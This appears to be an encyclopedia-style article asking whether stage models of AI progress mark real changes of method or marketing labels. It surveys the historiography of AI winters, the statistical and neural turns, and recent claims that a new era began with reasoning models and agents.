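# Stage Models of AI Progress: Changes of Method or Marketing Labels

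## Kinds of stage model and what each one claims

A stage model of AI progress divides the development of artificial intelligence into named phases in a fixed order. A common version runs from symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand, to deep learning, in which programs learn from data, and then to chatbots, reasoning models and agents. Scholars, military research agencies, AI laboratories and software vendors have drawn up such models. They disagree about how many stages there are and what separates them, and critics doubt whether some of the stages differ in their technology at all.

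On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that worked through problems at length before answering. In an announcement tagged "Product", OpenAI (2024) said it was "resetting the counter back to 1" because the model represented a new level of capability. It also promised more models in the earlier GPT series and warned that its existing model, GPT-4o, would remain more capable for many common uses in the near term. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called o1 "the beginning of a new paradigm" in a post that also called it flawed and limited, according to ITPro's *OpenAI Strawberry*. Three months later, OpenAI previewed its next reasoning models, o3, and Altman said they began the "next phase" of AI, as Fortune (2024) reported.

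So within one autumn the same line of models was called a new generation, a new paradigm, a new phase and a new product. These labels mean different things. "Generation" implies that o1 ranks above GPT-4o on some scale that applies to both. In mathematics it clearly did. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that on AIME, a hard American high-school competition, GPT-4o scored about 9% with one attempt per problem, o1-preview 45%, and the full o1, then unreleased, 74%. But on some ordinary writing tasks human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o, and the overall gap looks smaller than the mathematical one. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page lists the model at 134 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, and GPT-4o at 128. The best model on the same page has 173.

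"Paradigm" is a claim about method, so scores can't settle it. The relevant evidence is OpenAI's description of a new training process, which the company wrote has substantially different limits on growth from the older one. "Product" is a much weaker claim, which is true as soon as a company offers something new with its own name.

### What a stage model asserts

Anyone who proposes a stage model is committed to four claims. The first is that phases exist, meaning that systems in one phase have more in common with each other than with systems outside it. The second is that the phases come in a fixed order. The third is that the boundaries can be dated or, where the stages are levels of ability, tied to a test that a system passes or fails. The fourth is that systems on either side of a boundary differ in some important way that would matter even if nobody had named it.

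A scheme can get some of these right and others wrong, and order is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's internal five-level ladder puts agents above "reasoners", while *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) puts an "agentic" language model on its second-lowest rung, with AutoGPT, a 2023 program that let a language model pursue a goal in a loop, as the defining example. The two ladders differ on whether agents came before or after reasoning models, most likely because they use the same word for systems of very different competence. That makes it hard to say when the "agent stage" began.

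Stage models also disagree about when machine learning took over from hand-written rules. Slides from DARPA (2018), the US military's research agency, put the start in the 1990s. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) begins its statistical era in 1986. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Colin Garvey, 2018) places the machine-learning boom more than a decade after 1997. The dates differ because each source counts a different moment as the beginning, not because any of them has the facts wrong. A technique can revive in one decade, become the ordinary way of working in the next, and attract a rush of money in the one after that.

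### Four things to divide

Much of the confusion clears once one asks what a given scheme is cutting up. There are four common answers.

Some stage models divide the field's past into periods. Garvey borrows one from Yutaka Matsuo, a Japanese AI developer, who counts three booms, with a bust after each of the first two. Garvey explains the cycle mainly by promises, credibility and funding. Techniques change from boom to boom, and expert systems, which encoded the knowledge of human specialists, belong to the second. But a boom ends when sponsors stop believing the promises.

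Eras of method divide AI progress by how systems are built. DARPA's three waves belong here, as does the "era of experience" that the researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton announced in 2025. Baciak and colleagues go furthest. They reject the idea that progress is continuous and borrow "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology, the theory that long periods of stability give way to short bursts of change. They define each of their five eras by a dominant computational paradigm, and each boundary by an innovation that ended the previous paradigm's dominance. Some of their boundaries fit this definition, such as AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Others, such as the 1956 Dartmouth conference and the collapse of expert systems, are not innovations in method. Within the current era they mark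 off shorter epochs, including one that starts with ChatGPT in November 2022, because of mass consumer adoption, and another that starts with o1 in September 2024. A change in who uses a technology is a different kind of boundary from a change in how engineers train it, though it may well matter more to the world.

Capability ladders divide a scale of ability and need not refer to time. The best known is in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Above the lowest levels, the cut-offs are percentiles. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper grades narrow and general systems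 separately, and the levels do not follow chronological order. In 2023 it put ChatGPT on Level 1 for general systems and Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, on Level 4 for narrow ones. AlphaGo, which learned the game of Go by training, shares that level with Deep Blue. The shared level is intentional, because the paper's first principle is to judge what a system can do and ignore the mechanism. A move up the ladder is therefore not by itself evidence that the method changed.

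A ladder of levels does not imply that progress comes in jumps. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes the DeepMind levels as important stages on the path to general intelligence, but also as resting on a continuous, multidimensional notion of intelligence. The two descriptions are compatible because a continuous scale can be divided into levels, as when exam boards convert marks into letter grades. Other ladders choose their cut-offs differently. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) places the turning point between its lowest two levels at the full replacement of humans in real-world tasks, while the Kardashev-style scale sets numerical thresholds that each domain can tighten over time.

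Finally, industry waves divide up what companies sell. Nvidia, the chip maker, has presented AI as moving from perception through generative and agentic AI to "physical AI". Salesforce, which sells business software, introduced its agents in 2024 as a third wave.

The table lists eight schemes. Launchbury began presenting the three waves in 2015 to put his DARPA office's research portfolio into context, according to *John Launchbury*, a page from Galois, the company he founded. The OpenAI levels became public through a Bloomberg report that Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* summarises.

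| Scheme | Date | Stages | What marks a boundary | Made for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three booms (Matsuo, in Garvey) | 2015 | Boom 1, Boom 2, Boom 3, with busts between | Rise or collapse of promise and funding | Japanese AI community |
| Three waves (Launchbury, DARPA) | 2015 | Handcrafted knowledge; statistical learning; contextual adaptation | How the system gets its knowledge | DARPA's research office |
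| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | 2023 | No AI; Emerging; Competent; Expert; Virtuoso; Superhuman | Performance against skilled adults | Researchers, policymakers, regulators |
| Three AGI levels (*How Far Are We From AGI*) | 2024 | Current systems; superhuman AGI; ultimate AGI | How far the system still needs humans | Researchers |
| Five levels (OpenAI) | 2024 | Chatbots; reasoners; agents; innovators; organizations | Kind of work the AI can do | OpenAI's staff, at first |
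| Waves of AI (Nvidia) | 2025 | Perception; generative; agentic; physical AI | New kind of application | Customers, developers, investors |
| Kardashev-style scale | 2025 | AAI-0 (fixed automation) to AAI-4 (full AGI) | Numerical thresholds on several measures | Evaluators and auditors |
| Five eras (Baciak and colleagues) | 2026 | Origins; symbolic; statistical; deep networks; generative AI | Event that displaces the dominant paradigm | Researchers, institutions using AI |

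### How developers build a system

Readers need to know roughly what the method is to judge whether a boundary between stages marks a change in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, plainly describes the main steps.

Nearly all current systems are neural networks: programs made of many simple units in layers, with connections of varying strength between them. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths, or weights, so that it does a little better next time. Nobody writes down the rules that the network ends up following. In a network for images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces. "Deep learning" is the name for this way of training networks with many layers. The work takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and compute, in the sense used here, is the number of arithmetic operations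 that go into training or running a model. (In the industry the word also covers the chips and data centers themselves.)

Pretraining comes first and has traditionally taken the most compute. A language model learns to predict text from an immense number of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not tailored to a particular task. Fine-tuning then trains it further on narrower material, such as a large collection of radiological images for a medical system.

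In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries things and receives a reward for good results. The source of the reward makes a large difference. It can be human judgments of which answer people prefer, which OpenAI already used for the first ChatGPT, or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code works. "RL" alone is therefore a poor name for a stage, because developers used it on both sides of the supposed line between chatbots and reasoning models.

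A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, largely by RL, to write out long working, usually called a chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. An ordinary model answered "sugar cube" and justified each line. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. Reasoning models need additional compute both in training and each time they answer a question.

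An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to what they return. Its scaffold is the software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop that calls the model at each step. Agents make it important to distinguish models from products. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. A company can launch an "agent" by retraining a model to act over many steps or by putting a better scaffold around a model it already has, and customers might not be able to tell which it did. The difference matters a great deal in deciding whether agents are a new stage of method, although a sufficiently inventive scaffold might also count as a change of method.

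Developers and outside testers measure all this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks can mislead because the questions may leak into the training data, and good scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. They can also become too easy. By September 2024 the leading models did so well on two popular mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, that OpenAI no longer found them useful for telling models apart. This matters for stage models because scores on a test that starts out too hard for every model stay flat for years, climb steeply, then level off once the models have mastered it. A reader who looks only at that curve will see a leap even if the underlying ability grew at a constant rate.

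### Three answers

The first of three views is that stages are real, meaning that at least some boundaries mark changes in how developers build or train systems whose results the earlier method could not have matched at similar cost. The second, the continuity view, is that capability grows fairly steadily through many small improvements, and observers draw the boundaries afterwards. The third, more suspicious view is that the labels follow marketing, so a new stage appears when somebody has a product to launch or money to raise, whether or not training has changed.

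All three found support in o1 within days of its release. OpenAI's account of large-scale RL on the chain of thought fits the first. The software developer Simon Willison came closer to the second in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, where he wrote that one could think of the models as a specialised extension of "think step by step", a prompting trick that users had been exploring since 2022. OpenAI's charts also give this continuity view some support, since accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with compute, both in training and at the time of answering. GZERO Media (2024) raised the third when it asked whether "reasoning" was only marketing-speak for more sophisticated pattern-matching.

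The first view concerns how people build systems, the second how measured ability changes over time, and the third why a name appears when it does, so more than one can apply to the same boundary. All three may well apply to o1. A company can change its training method, get results that improve smoothly with compute, and choose the name and its timing with buyers in mind. A steady trend could even consist of repeated changes of method, each arriving as the gains from the last one shrink. The remaining disagreement is about particular boundaries. If the old method could have produced the same results for about the same money, that boundary was not a turning point in method, however sharply the scores rose or the names changed.

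## How historians have divided AI's past, and how the standard periods hold up

Periodisation means dividing the past into periods and choosing where each begins and ends. Historians usually divide AI's history into five periods. In the standard account, the field's founders begin with great confidence at the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. Their promises fail, and funders withdraw in a first "AI winter". Expert systems revive the field in the 1980s, a second winter follows, and deep learning revives it again in the 2010s. Wikipedia dates the winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, as the historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023).

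Most of the people who wrote this story worked in the field or were close to it. Garvey names Pamela McCorduck, Daniel Crevier, Rodney Brooks and Nils Nilsson, and complains that such histories usually take a narrowly American view. McCorduck was an advocate for AI as well as a chronicler of it. In 1983 she and Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems, published a book urging Americans to start a large national AI project.

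Haigh observes that insiders have built the story of AI explicitly around shifts in government funding, although scientists who write history usually concentrate on ideas and leave money to the professional historians. He thinks the field was unusually exposed to such shifts because a handful of laboratories did most of the early work, needed very expensive computers and produced little that anyone could sell. The standard periods therefore largely reflect changes in the relationship between a few laboratories and their funders.

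The term "AI winter" began as a forecast, and later writers applied it to the 1970s, now counted as the first winter. In 1984 the Yale professor Drew McDermott told a panel at the field's main American conference that if expectations stayed so high, companies might fail, funding might vanish and researchers might rename their projects. He said some people were calling this scenario the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

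### Booms, promises and threats

Garvey's account of the United States builds on Matsuo's three booms and keeps both winters, but explains them differently than the insiders do. In the first boom, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music. Predictions like these helped persuade ARPA, as DARPA was first called, to fund AI generously. ARPA began to cut that funding when the predicted machines failed to appear.

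Garvey argues that Feigenbaum promoted the second boom with a threat instead of the earlier promise. Japan had announced a $500 million "Fifth Generation" computing project, and Feigenbaum toured American computer science departments warning that it could make Japan the dominant industrial power. The project was basic research with no commercial products planned, but the warning still worked. American companies formed a research consortium, DARPA launched a billion-dollar program, and Europe committed $1.5 billion over five years. Garvey puts the bottom of the following bust in 1996, when Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue in their first match.

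This explains well why funding rose and fell, but it is less useful for dating changes in method. In *AI Can Be Analogous to Steam Power*, the historians Simos, Konstantis and colleagues (2022) object that it also concedes too much to insiders, because Garvey still attributes the winters to AI's inability to do what people had promised. They propose two periods with no winters, based on about a hundred articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *Scientific American*, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* between the early 1960s and 2020. Up to the late 1980s, writers discussed automation in terms of employment and a coming post-industrial society. From the 1990s they moved towards "AI ethics" and a fourth industrial revolution. A hundred articles is a small sample for dividing sixty years into periods, but it suggests that public argument about AI need not follow the successes and failures of AI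 research.

### Was there a first winter?

Haigh's answer is no. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after five years usually considered among the worst for AI, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

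He also looked at Google's Ngram Viewer, which tracks how often a phrase appears in a large body of English text. Growth in the use of "artificial intelligence" stalled in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age, but the phrase became steadily more common through the 1970s.

These measures are indirect, since joining an interest group costs little and a researcher who has just lost a grant might well stay a member. Computing was also expanding very quickly. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. Some of SIGART's growth must reflect that expansion, but probably not all of it, given the comparison with the rest of the ACM. Haigh calls the figures a first step. Still, a general collapse is hard to reconcile with an international conference that drew nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977, or with the founding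 of a national AI association in 1979.

The usual explanation for the winter also looks doubtful. Most accounts blame the Lighthill report of 1973, in which the mathematician James Lighthill attacked ambitious AI research in Britain. The British research council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh, and Haigh finds it unclear how, or whether, that led to an international retreat from AI. In the same year, the US Congress barred ARPA from funding work without direct military relevance because members worried about the Pentagon's influence over universities. That rule would have restricted AI funding even if the research had been going well.

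The best defence of the older view is that funding did fall at a few leading laboratories, which had a disproportionate influence on the field. Garvey reports that Hans Moravec, a prominent roboticist, told Crevier that ARPA felt duped and that some groups saw contracts of two million dollars a year "cut to almost nothing". Haigh accepts that the elite suffered most from any slowdown. The podcast network TWiT summarises his position as a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon without a crisis for most working researchers. But ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford. At the 1977 conference, six of the nine invited papers came from Simon, Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and the founders' academic descendants. Cuts at these places could change the whole field's agenda even while its membership kept growing.

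Even the extent of the cuts to elite researchers is disputed. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, write that DARPA shielded these researchers from the attacks of 1971–1974. They cite Feigenbaum, who recalled that when researchers struggled to invent military uses for their work, DARPA's staff wrote the justifications for them. Garvey also quotes Feigenbaum, who remembered the change in the early 1970s as the "end of Eden". The two memories could both be accurate if the money kept coming with more conditions attached, but they come from interviews in 1989 and 2007. Year-by-year budgets for each laboratory would be better evidence.

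Particular subjects certainly suffered deep funding cuts. American support for machine translation dried up after a damning report in 1966. According to Koch and Peterson, criticism from John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, largely ended funding for computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, apart from one more attempt at speech recognition. Neither cut fits the dates 1974–1980. The field seems to have had several local losses with different causes rather than a general winter.

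### The expert-system bubble and the long slump

Haigh accepts that there was a second AI winter but thinks the standard dates make it too short. His *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) describes a 1980s bubble around expert systems, followed by a two-decade slump.

To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts, wrote candidate rules, loaded them into a program that could chain them together, and ran test cases. When an answer was wrong, the engineer traced the chain back to the faulty rule and asked the expert how to fix it. The best-known commercial example, XCON, helped the computer maker DEC turn customers' requirements into machine configurations. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC boasted that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

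Success stories like this one attracted investors. One founder recalled that a new expert-system company seemed to appear every week. The government added money that Feigenbaum's warnings had helped to release, and DARPA based its program on the assumption that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers got faster.

The weakness of expert systems was maintenance. Firms that bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to look after it, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff working on its rule bases and the systems around them. Few companies could afford that. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, and it later moved its computer research towards high-performance numerical computing. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also went from a disputed academic idea to software sold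 by startups. Relational databases became standard in business, so a research field that depends on hype in its early years won't necessarily go bust.

Several measures show the decline, but they differ on how long it lasted. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its low around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Mentions of artificial intelligence in books were still falling in 2010, when they were at less than a third of their peak. Nobody received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for AI work between 1995 and 2010.

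But universities kept teaching AI. In 1991 the ACM's model curriculum made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas for every computer science student, and Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Companies also kept using rule-based automation, which they now called "business logic". AI did lose money and prestige in the United States and Britain, but teaching and use declined much less.

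### The boundary moves with what is counted

The clearest case is speech recognition, where the method that later defined a new era was developed during the old one. In the 1970s IBM wanted new uses for its mainframes, and a group under Fred Jelinek began training statistical models to transcribe speech. They used a hidden Markov model, which in this application chooses between words that sound alike by estimating how likely each is to follow the previous word. Such a model needs a lot of text, and IBM's richest source was 100 million words of legal documents that it had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust suit.

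By 1984 IBM's system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of five thousand, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. Haigh notes that nobody at IBM thought of this as AI, while ARPA had classed its own speech program of the 1970s as AI. A historian who looks only for work labeled AI will therefore find expert systems in 1984 and miss the beginnings of what replaced them. Statistical language processing starts in the 1970s if we date it by method, but around 1992 if we date it by what most researchers in the field did, because that is when statistical parsing displaced hand-written rules.

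Koch and Peterson put the turning point in 1987 because they define it by a change in how researchers judged each other's work. In 1985 a DARPA program manager, Allen Sears, proposed that teams compete on a dataset they had not seen before, with a grant for the most accurate system. In the first contest, in 1987, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon competed against a hidden Markov model from the company BBN, and the statistical system narrowly won. A year later, against five more invited teams, the statistical system won decisively. From 45 interviews, archives and a large set of papers, Koch and Peterson conclude that this practice, benchmarking, reorganised the field. They divide its history into a symbolic era to 1987, a benchmarking era to 2011 and a deep learning era from 2012 to the end of their study in 2021.

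On this scheme, the second winter, which the standard story treats as a decline, is when AI researchers learned to measure progress. Koch and Peterson may overstate the novelty, since *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, traces benchmarks to the late 1950s and describes them as dormant in the 1970s before their return in the late 1980s. Even so, their argument shows that research methods can improve during a funding bust.

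Neural networks raise a different problem, because the people who won an argument also wrote its history. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise simple images. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not learn certain patterns. In the usual telling, this proof ended research on neural networks until the 1980s. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, in a 1996 article in *Social Studies of Science*, argues that researchers could interpret the mathematics in quite different ways. In his account, the view that neural networks had no future prevailed because the symbolic approach was gaining institutions, resources and authority, and people rewrote the official history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. If he is right, 1969 marks a shift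 in who controlled the field more than a discovery about what neural networks could do.

The date of neural networks' return is just as unsettled. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) searched the Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, for terms typical of symbolic AI and of neural networks. They found 65,522 symbolic papers and 106,278 on neural networks, and compared the two groups' influence by citations. Symbolic work became more influential from the early 1960s, and neural networks clearly overtook it again in the mid-1990s.

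Koch and Peterson reach a very different answer using 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. They estimated how fast papers on five approaches appeared and looked for statistically significant changes in the rate. In their data, research on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, it had been losing ground to other statistical methods, such as support vector machines, which sort examples into classes by finding the widest gap between them.

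Much of this gap of nearly twenty years probably arises because the two studies compare neural networks with different things. Cardon and colleagues measure them against symbolic AI alone, so a decline in expert systems would by itself raise their ratio in the 1990s. Their database also covers many fields beyond the specialist conferences. Koch and Peterson compare neural networks with the rival methods AI researchers were actually choosing between. The mid-1990s is a reasonable date for when neural networks beat symbolic AI, but 2013 is a much better date for when they took over AI research, and it fits Haigh's judgment that they stayed marginal until the 2010s.

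The change came later still in the rest of science. *From inference to prediction* (2026), which tracks methods across the scientific literature, finds that since 2015 work using deep learning and AI has grown faster than overall scientific output in all four of the broad domains it covers.

### Letting the data choose the periods

Ashton Anderson, Dan McFarland and Dan Jurafsky (2012) tried to avoid choosing the boundaries in advance. They used a program to sort papers from 1980 to 2008 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, into topics, and then tracked which topics the same authors worked on. They counted periods in which this pattern stayed stable as epochs and found four: 1980–1988, 1989–1994, a transition to 2001, and a more integrated field from 2002. The second epoch coincides with a run of government-sponsored contests, which brought in new researchers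 and linked the older topics to later probabilistic ones. This is good support for Koch and Peterson's emphasis on benchmarking because it comes from a different method and doesn't rely on anyone's recollections.

For a simpler count, published in MIT Technology Review in 2019, Karen Hao tracked the words in the abstracts of 16,625 papers from the AI section of the preprint server arXiv, up to November 2018. She found a shift to machine learning around the turn of the century, a rise of neural networks from the early 2010s and growing interest in reinforcement learning in the few years before the count. The sequence is plausible, but the early part rests on far fewer papers than the later part, and the sample includes only papers that researchers chose to post.

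Counting words has a more general weakness as a test of whether stages are real or only labels, because it dates the spread of a vocabulary rather than changes in method. Jelinek's group would hardly appear in a search for "machine learning", and researchers who replace "neural network" with "deep learning" in their titles produce a trend without changing any code. Anderson and colleagues followed authors from topic to topic, which gets somewhat closer to what people were doing.

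For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language-processing researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, and checked their accounts against citations and word use in the ACL Anthology. The interviewees described a cycle that repeats every few years. After an influential paper, people rush to "exploit" its method by applying it to every available task. When the easy gains run out, they "explore", looking for flaws and alternatives until something new starts the next rush. Many interviewees called each turn of this cycle a "paradigm shift", a term most stage models use for much larger changes.

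The specialists interviewed could not agree on where they stood in the cycle. Most of those who discussed making models larger saw it as exploiting a known recipe, but a minority thought it counted as exploration because it was producing surprising behaviour. ChatGPT came out in the same month as the first interviews, so their disagreement shows how hard it was for specialists to place a boundary while living through it. Their memories of older boundaries also differ from the archives. Many placed the rise of benchmarks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, at least ten years after DARPA's first contest, presumably because that is when benchmarks reached their own part of the field.

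Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research*, looked for the causes of change in language-processing research. They found that tasks and methods mattered most, followed by datasets, and that metrics contributed very little. This may not contradict the view that measurement remade the field, though it appears to. A metric that hardly changes from year to year cannot explain why one year's research differs from the next, even if everyone works to improve their scores on it.

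### Periods that overlap

In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian of physics Peter Galison offered a way to make sense of such disagreements. He argued that in twentieth-century physics, theorists, experimenters and instrument builders had their own traditions, which broke at different dates. Many historians had instead pictured scientific revolutions as clean breaks in which theory, experiment and equipment all change together. Galison compared the traditions to rows in a brick wall, which is stronger because the joints in one row do not line up with those in the next. In the same way, physics could stay stable when a theory was replaced, because physicists kept their instruments and experimental habits.

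Algorithms, data, hardware and products can play the same role for AI. The dates below come mainly from Haigh and from Koch and Peterson, who similarly separate ideas, organisation and technology.

| Strand | Statistical speech and language processing | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 1960s: hidden Markov models exist | 1986: influential paper on back-propagation, a way to train several layers |
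| Data | From the 1970s: IBM's text collections; 1993: Penn Treebank, a shared body of analysed sentences | 2009: ImageNet, a large set of labelled images |
| Hardware | Early 1990s: cheaper processors and storage make mainframes unnecessary | 2007: researchers speed up training with graphics chips |
| Products | Late 1990s: dictation software for home computers; 2011: Siri on the iPhone | 1996: bank machines that read handwritten checks |

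In speech recognition, about thirty years passed between the algorithm and a product that ordinary people could use. Neural networks depart from the expected order. Banks were using them to read checks more than a decade before ImageNet existed or researchers moved training to graphics chips, because reading ten digits was a small enough problem for the data and computers of the time.

The table also helps to rank the standard boundaries. Around 2012, the year of AlexNet, large datasets and cheap parallel hardware were combined with an older family of algorithms, and publications surged within a year. In 1974, by contrast, the main change was in what some funders would pay for. Yet even the 2012 boundary depends on which strand of AI's history is being traced. Koch and Peterson insist that deep learning won because of data and computing power, without any major intellectual advance. A historian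 of algorithms could therefore reasonably put the break in 1986 and treat 2012 as the year the hardware caught up.

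## The case that stages mark real changes of method

People who think stages are real argue that at any given time AI is short of one thing above all, perhaps expert labour, data, computing power or ideas, and that effort spent on anything else achieves much less. Economists call this a binding constraint. A new stage begins when the binding constraint changes, because researchers then have to work differently. In 1984 someone building an AI system interviewed experts and wrote rules. In 2014 the same person would have collected labelled images and adjusted a network, and by 2022 would probably have been gathering text and chips for one enormous training run. On this view 2012 was a turning point because a shortage of data and chips no longer held neural networks back, even though that year's breakthrough used an algorithm from the 1980s.

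### From rules to data

DARPA's three waves fit this argument well. John Launchbury, who ran one of the agency's research offices, explained them by what each kind of system can and cannot do (DARPA, 2017). First-wave systems, such as the tax program TurboTax, reason well from rules that experts have written, but they can't learn and are poor at perceiving the world. DARPA (2019) told the US Senate that the cost and time of writing these rules by hand limited where people could use such systems. Second-wave systems learn statistical patterns from examples. They can recognise faces and speech, but have little ability to reason or apply what they know in a new domain.

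Launchbury's best evidence is DARPA's desert race for self-driving cars. In 2004 no car got further than eight miles along the 150-mile course, and Launchbury recalls vision systems that could not tell a shadow from a rock. A year later five cars finished, which he attributes mainly to machine learning and other probabilistic techniques. This is close to a controlled comparison, since the task stayed much the same while the method changed. But the teams also had another year to build and test their cars, so the new method may not explain all of the improvement.

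The waves overlap. Launchbury described first-wave technology as still important, and pointed to a DARPA contest in which programs based on it found security flaws in software. In *Powerful But Limited*, Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, also presented the first wave as still advancing. A new wave therefore adds a way of working without necessarily replacing the old one, which is a weaker claim than the word "stage" usually suggests but much easier to defend.

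The third wave was a forecast of systems that would build explanatory models of the world and learn from one or two examples, where a second-wave system might need 50,000. Launchbury thought this would require combining statistical learning with first-wave reasoning. Then in 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a purely statistical model that could pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. A much larger second-wave system had achieved, at least in part, one of the abilities that was supposed to mark the third wave. After ChatGPT appeared, Launchbury's *The Trajectory of AI* used the same three waves to explain language models. The scheme describes the move from rules to data well, but its record at predicting the next boundary is mixed.

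### Three accounts of 2025

In 2025 several prominent researchers announced that AI was crossing another boundary. They disagreed about which constraint had changed.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) distinguishes three eras of AI by the data that systems learn from. In the "era of simulation", programs mastered games such as Go, chess and StarCraft by reinforcement learning in a simulator with a clear score. This approach did not carry over to open-ended problems, which have no precisely defined score. In the "era of human data", developers avoided this problem by training on human text, which gave a single model a huge range of abilities. But the best human data is running out, and Silver and Sutton argue that a model trained to imitate people is unlikely to go far beyond what people know. In the "era of experience", agents will learn mostly from data they generate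 by acting and observing the results.

Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics system. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton want to go much further, with agents that learn continuously for years and are rewarded for measured outcomes, such as a student's exam results, instead of a rater's opinion of the agent's advice.

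Part of this forecast has held up. Silver and Sutton thought existing human data could not supply new theorems, among other things. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent AI results in mathematics, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be. Yet today's language models still start from human text, and a proof is unusually easy to reward because a computer can check it. Theorems are little evidence about the harder part of the forecast, which concerns agents that learn from messy, real-world results over years.

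Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, pointed to a different shortage, of ideas. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the field had gone through an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research "just with big computers". In the 1990s, as he tells it, people had good ideas but computers too small to prove them. After GPT-3, everyone knew that putting more data and compute into the same recipe would give a better model. Companies loved this because it made spending predictable, and nearly everyone started doing the same thing. He says that compute is now plentiful, but data for pretraining is finite and there are more companies than ideas.

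Sutskever supports this by pointing to how little compute some famous experiments used. AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips, and no single experiment for the original transformer used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became important only because people kept testing it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. This is a difficulty for his scheme, because if an idea needs scale before anyone can tell whether it is good, then ideas and compute are partly the same constraint.

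In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, drew the boundary in yet another place. In the first half of AI's history, he argued, inventing methods was the hard part. Researchers could turn any task that people already did into a benchmark, and credit went to whoever invented a better way of solving it. He noted that the paper introducing the transformer had more than 160,000 citations, while the report on the translation benchmark it was mainly tested on had about 1,300.

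Yao thinks this ended when reinforcement learning began to work across many kinds of task. For years researchers had concentrated on the learning algorithm and started each system with no knowledge. OpenAI built standard environments for games and web tasks, but agents trained in one domain did not transfer to another. Yao met the same problem in 2019, when a language model he trained on text adventures needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and could not play a new one. He says these systems lacked the general knowledge that comes from pretraining on text and the freedom to reason in words before acting. Once both were in place, the choice of algorithm mattered least. The hard part now is deciding what to train for and how to measure it, and he suggests researchers will need a mindset closer to a product manager's.

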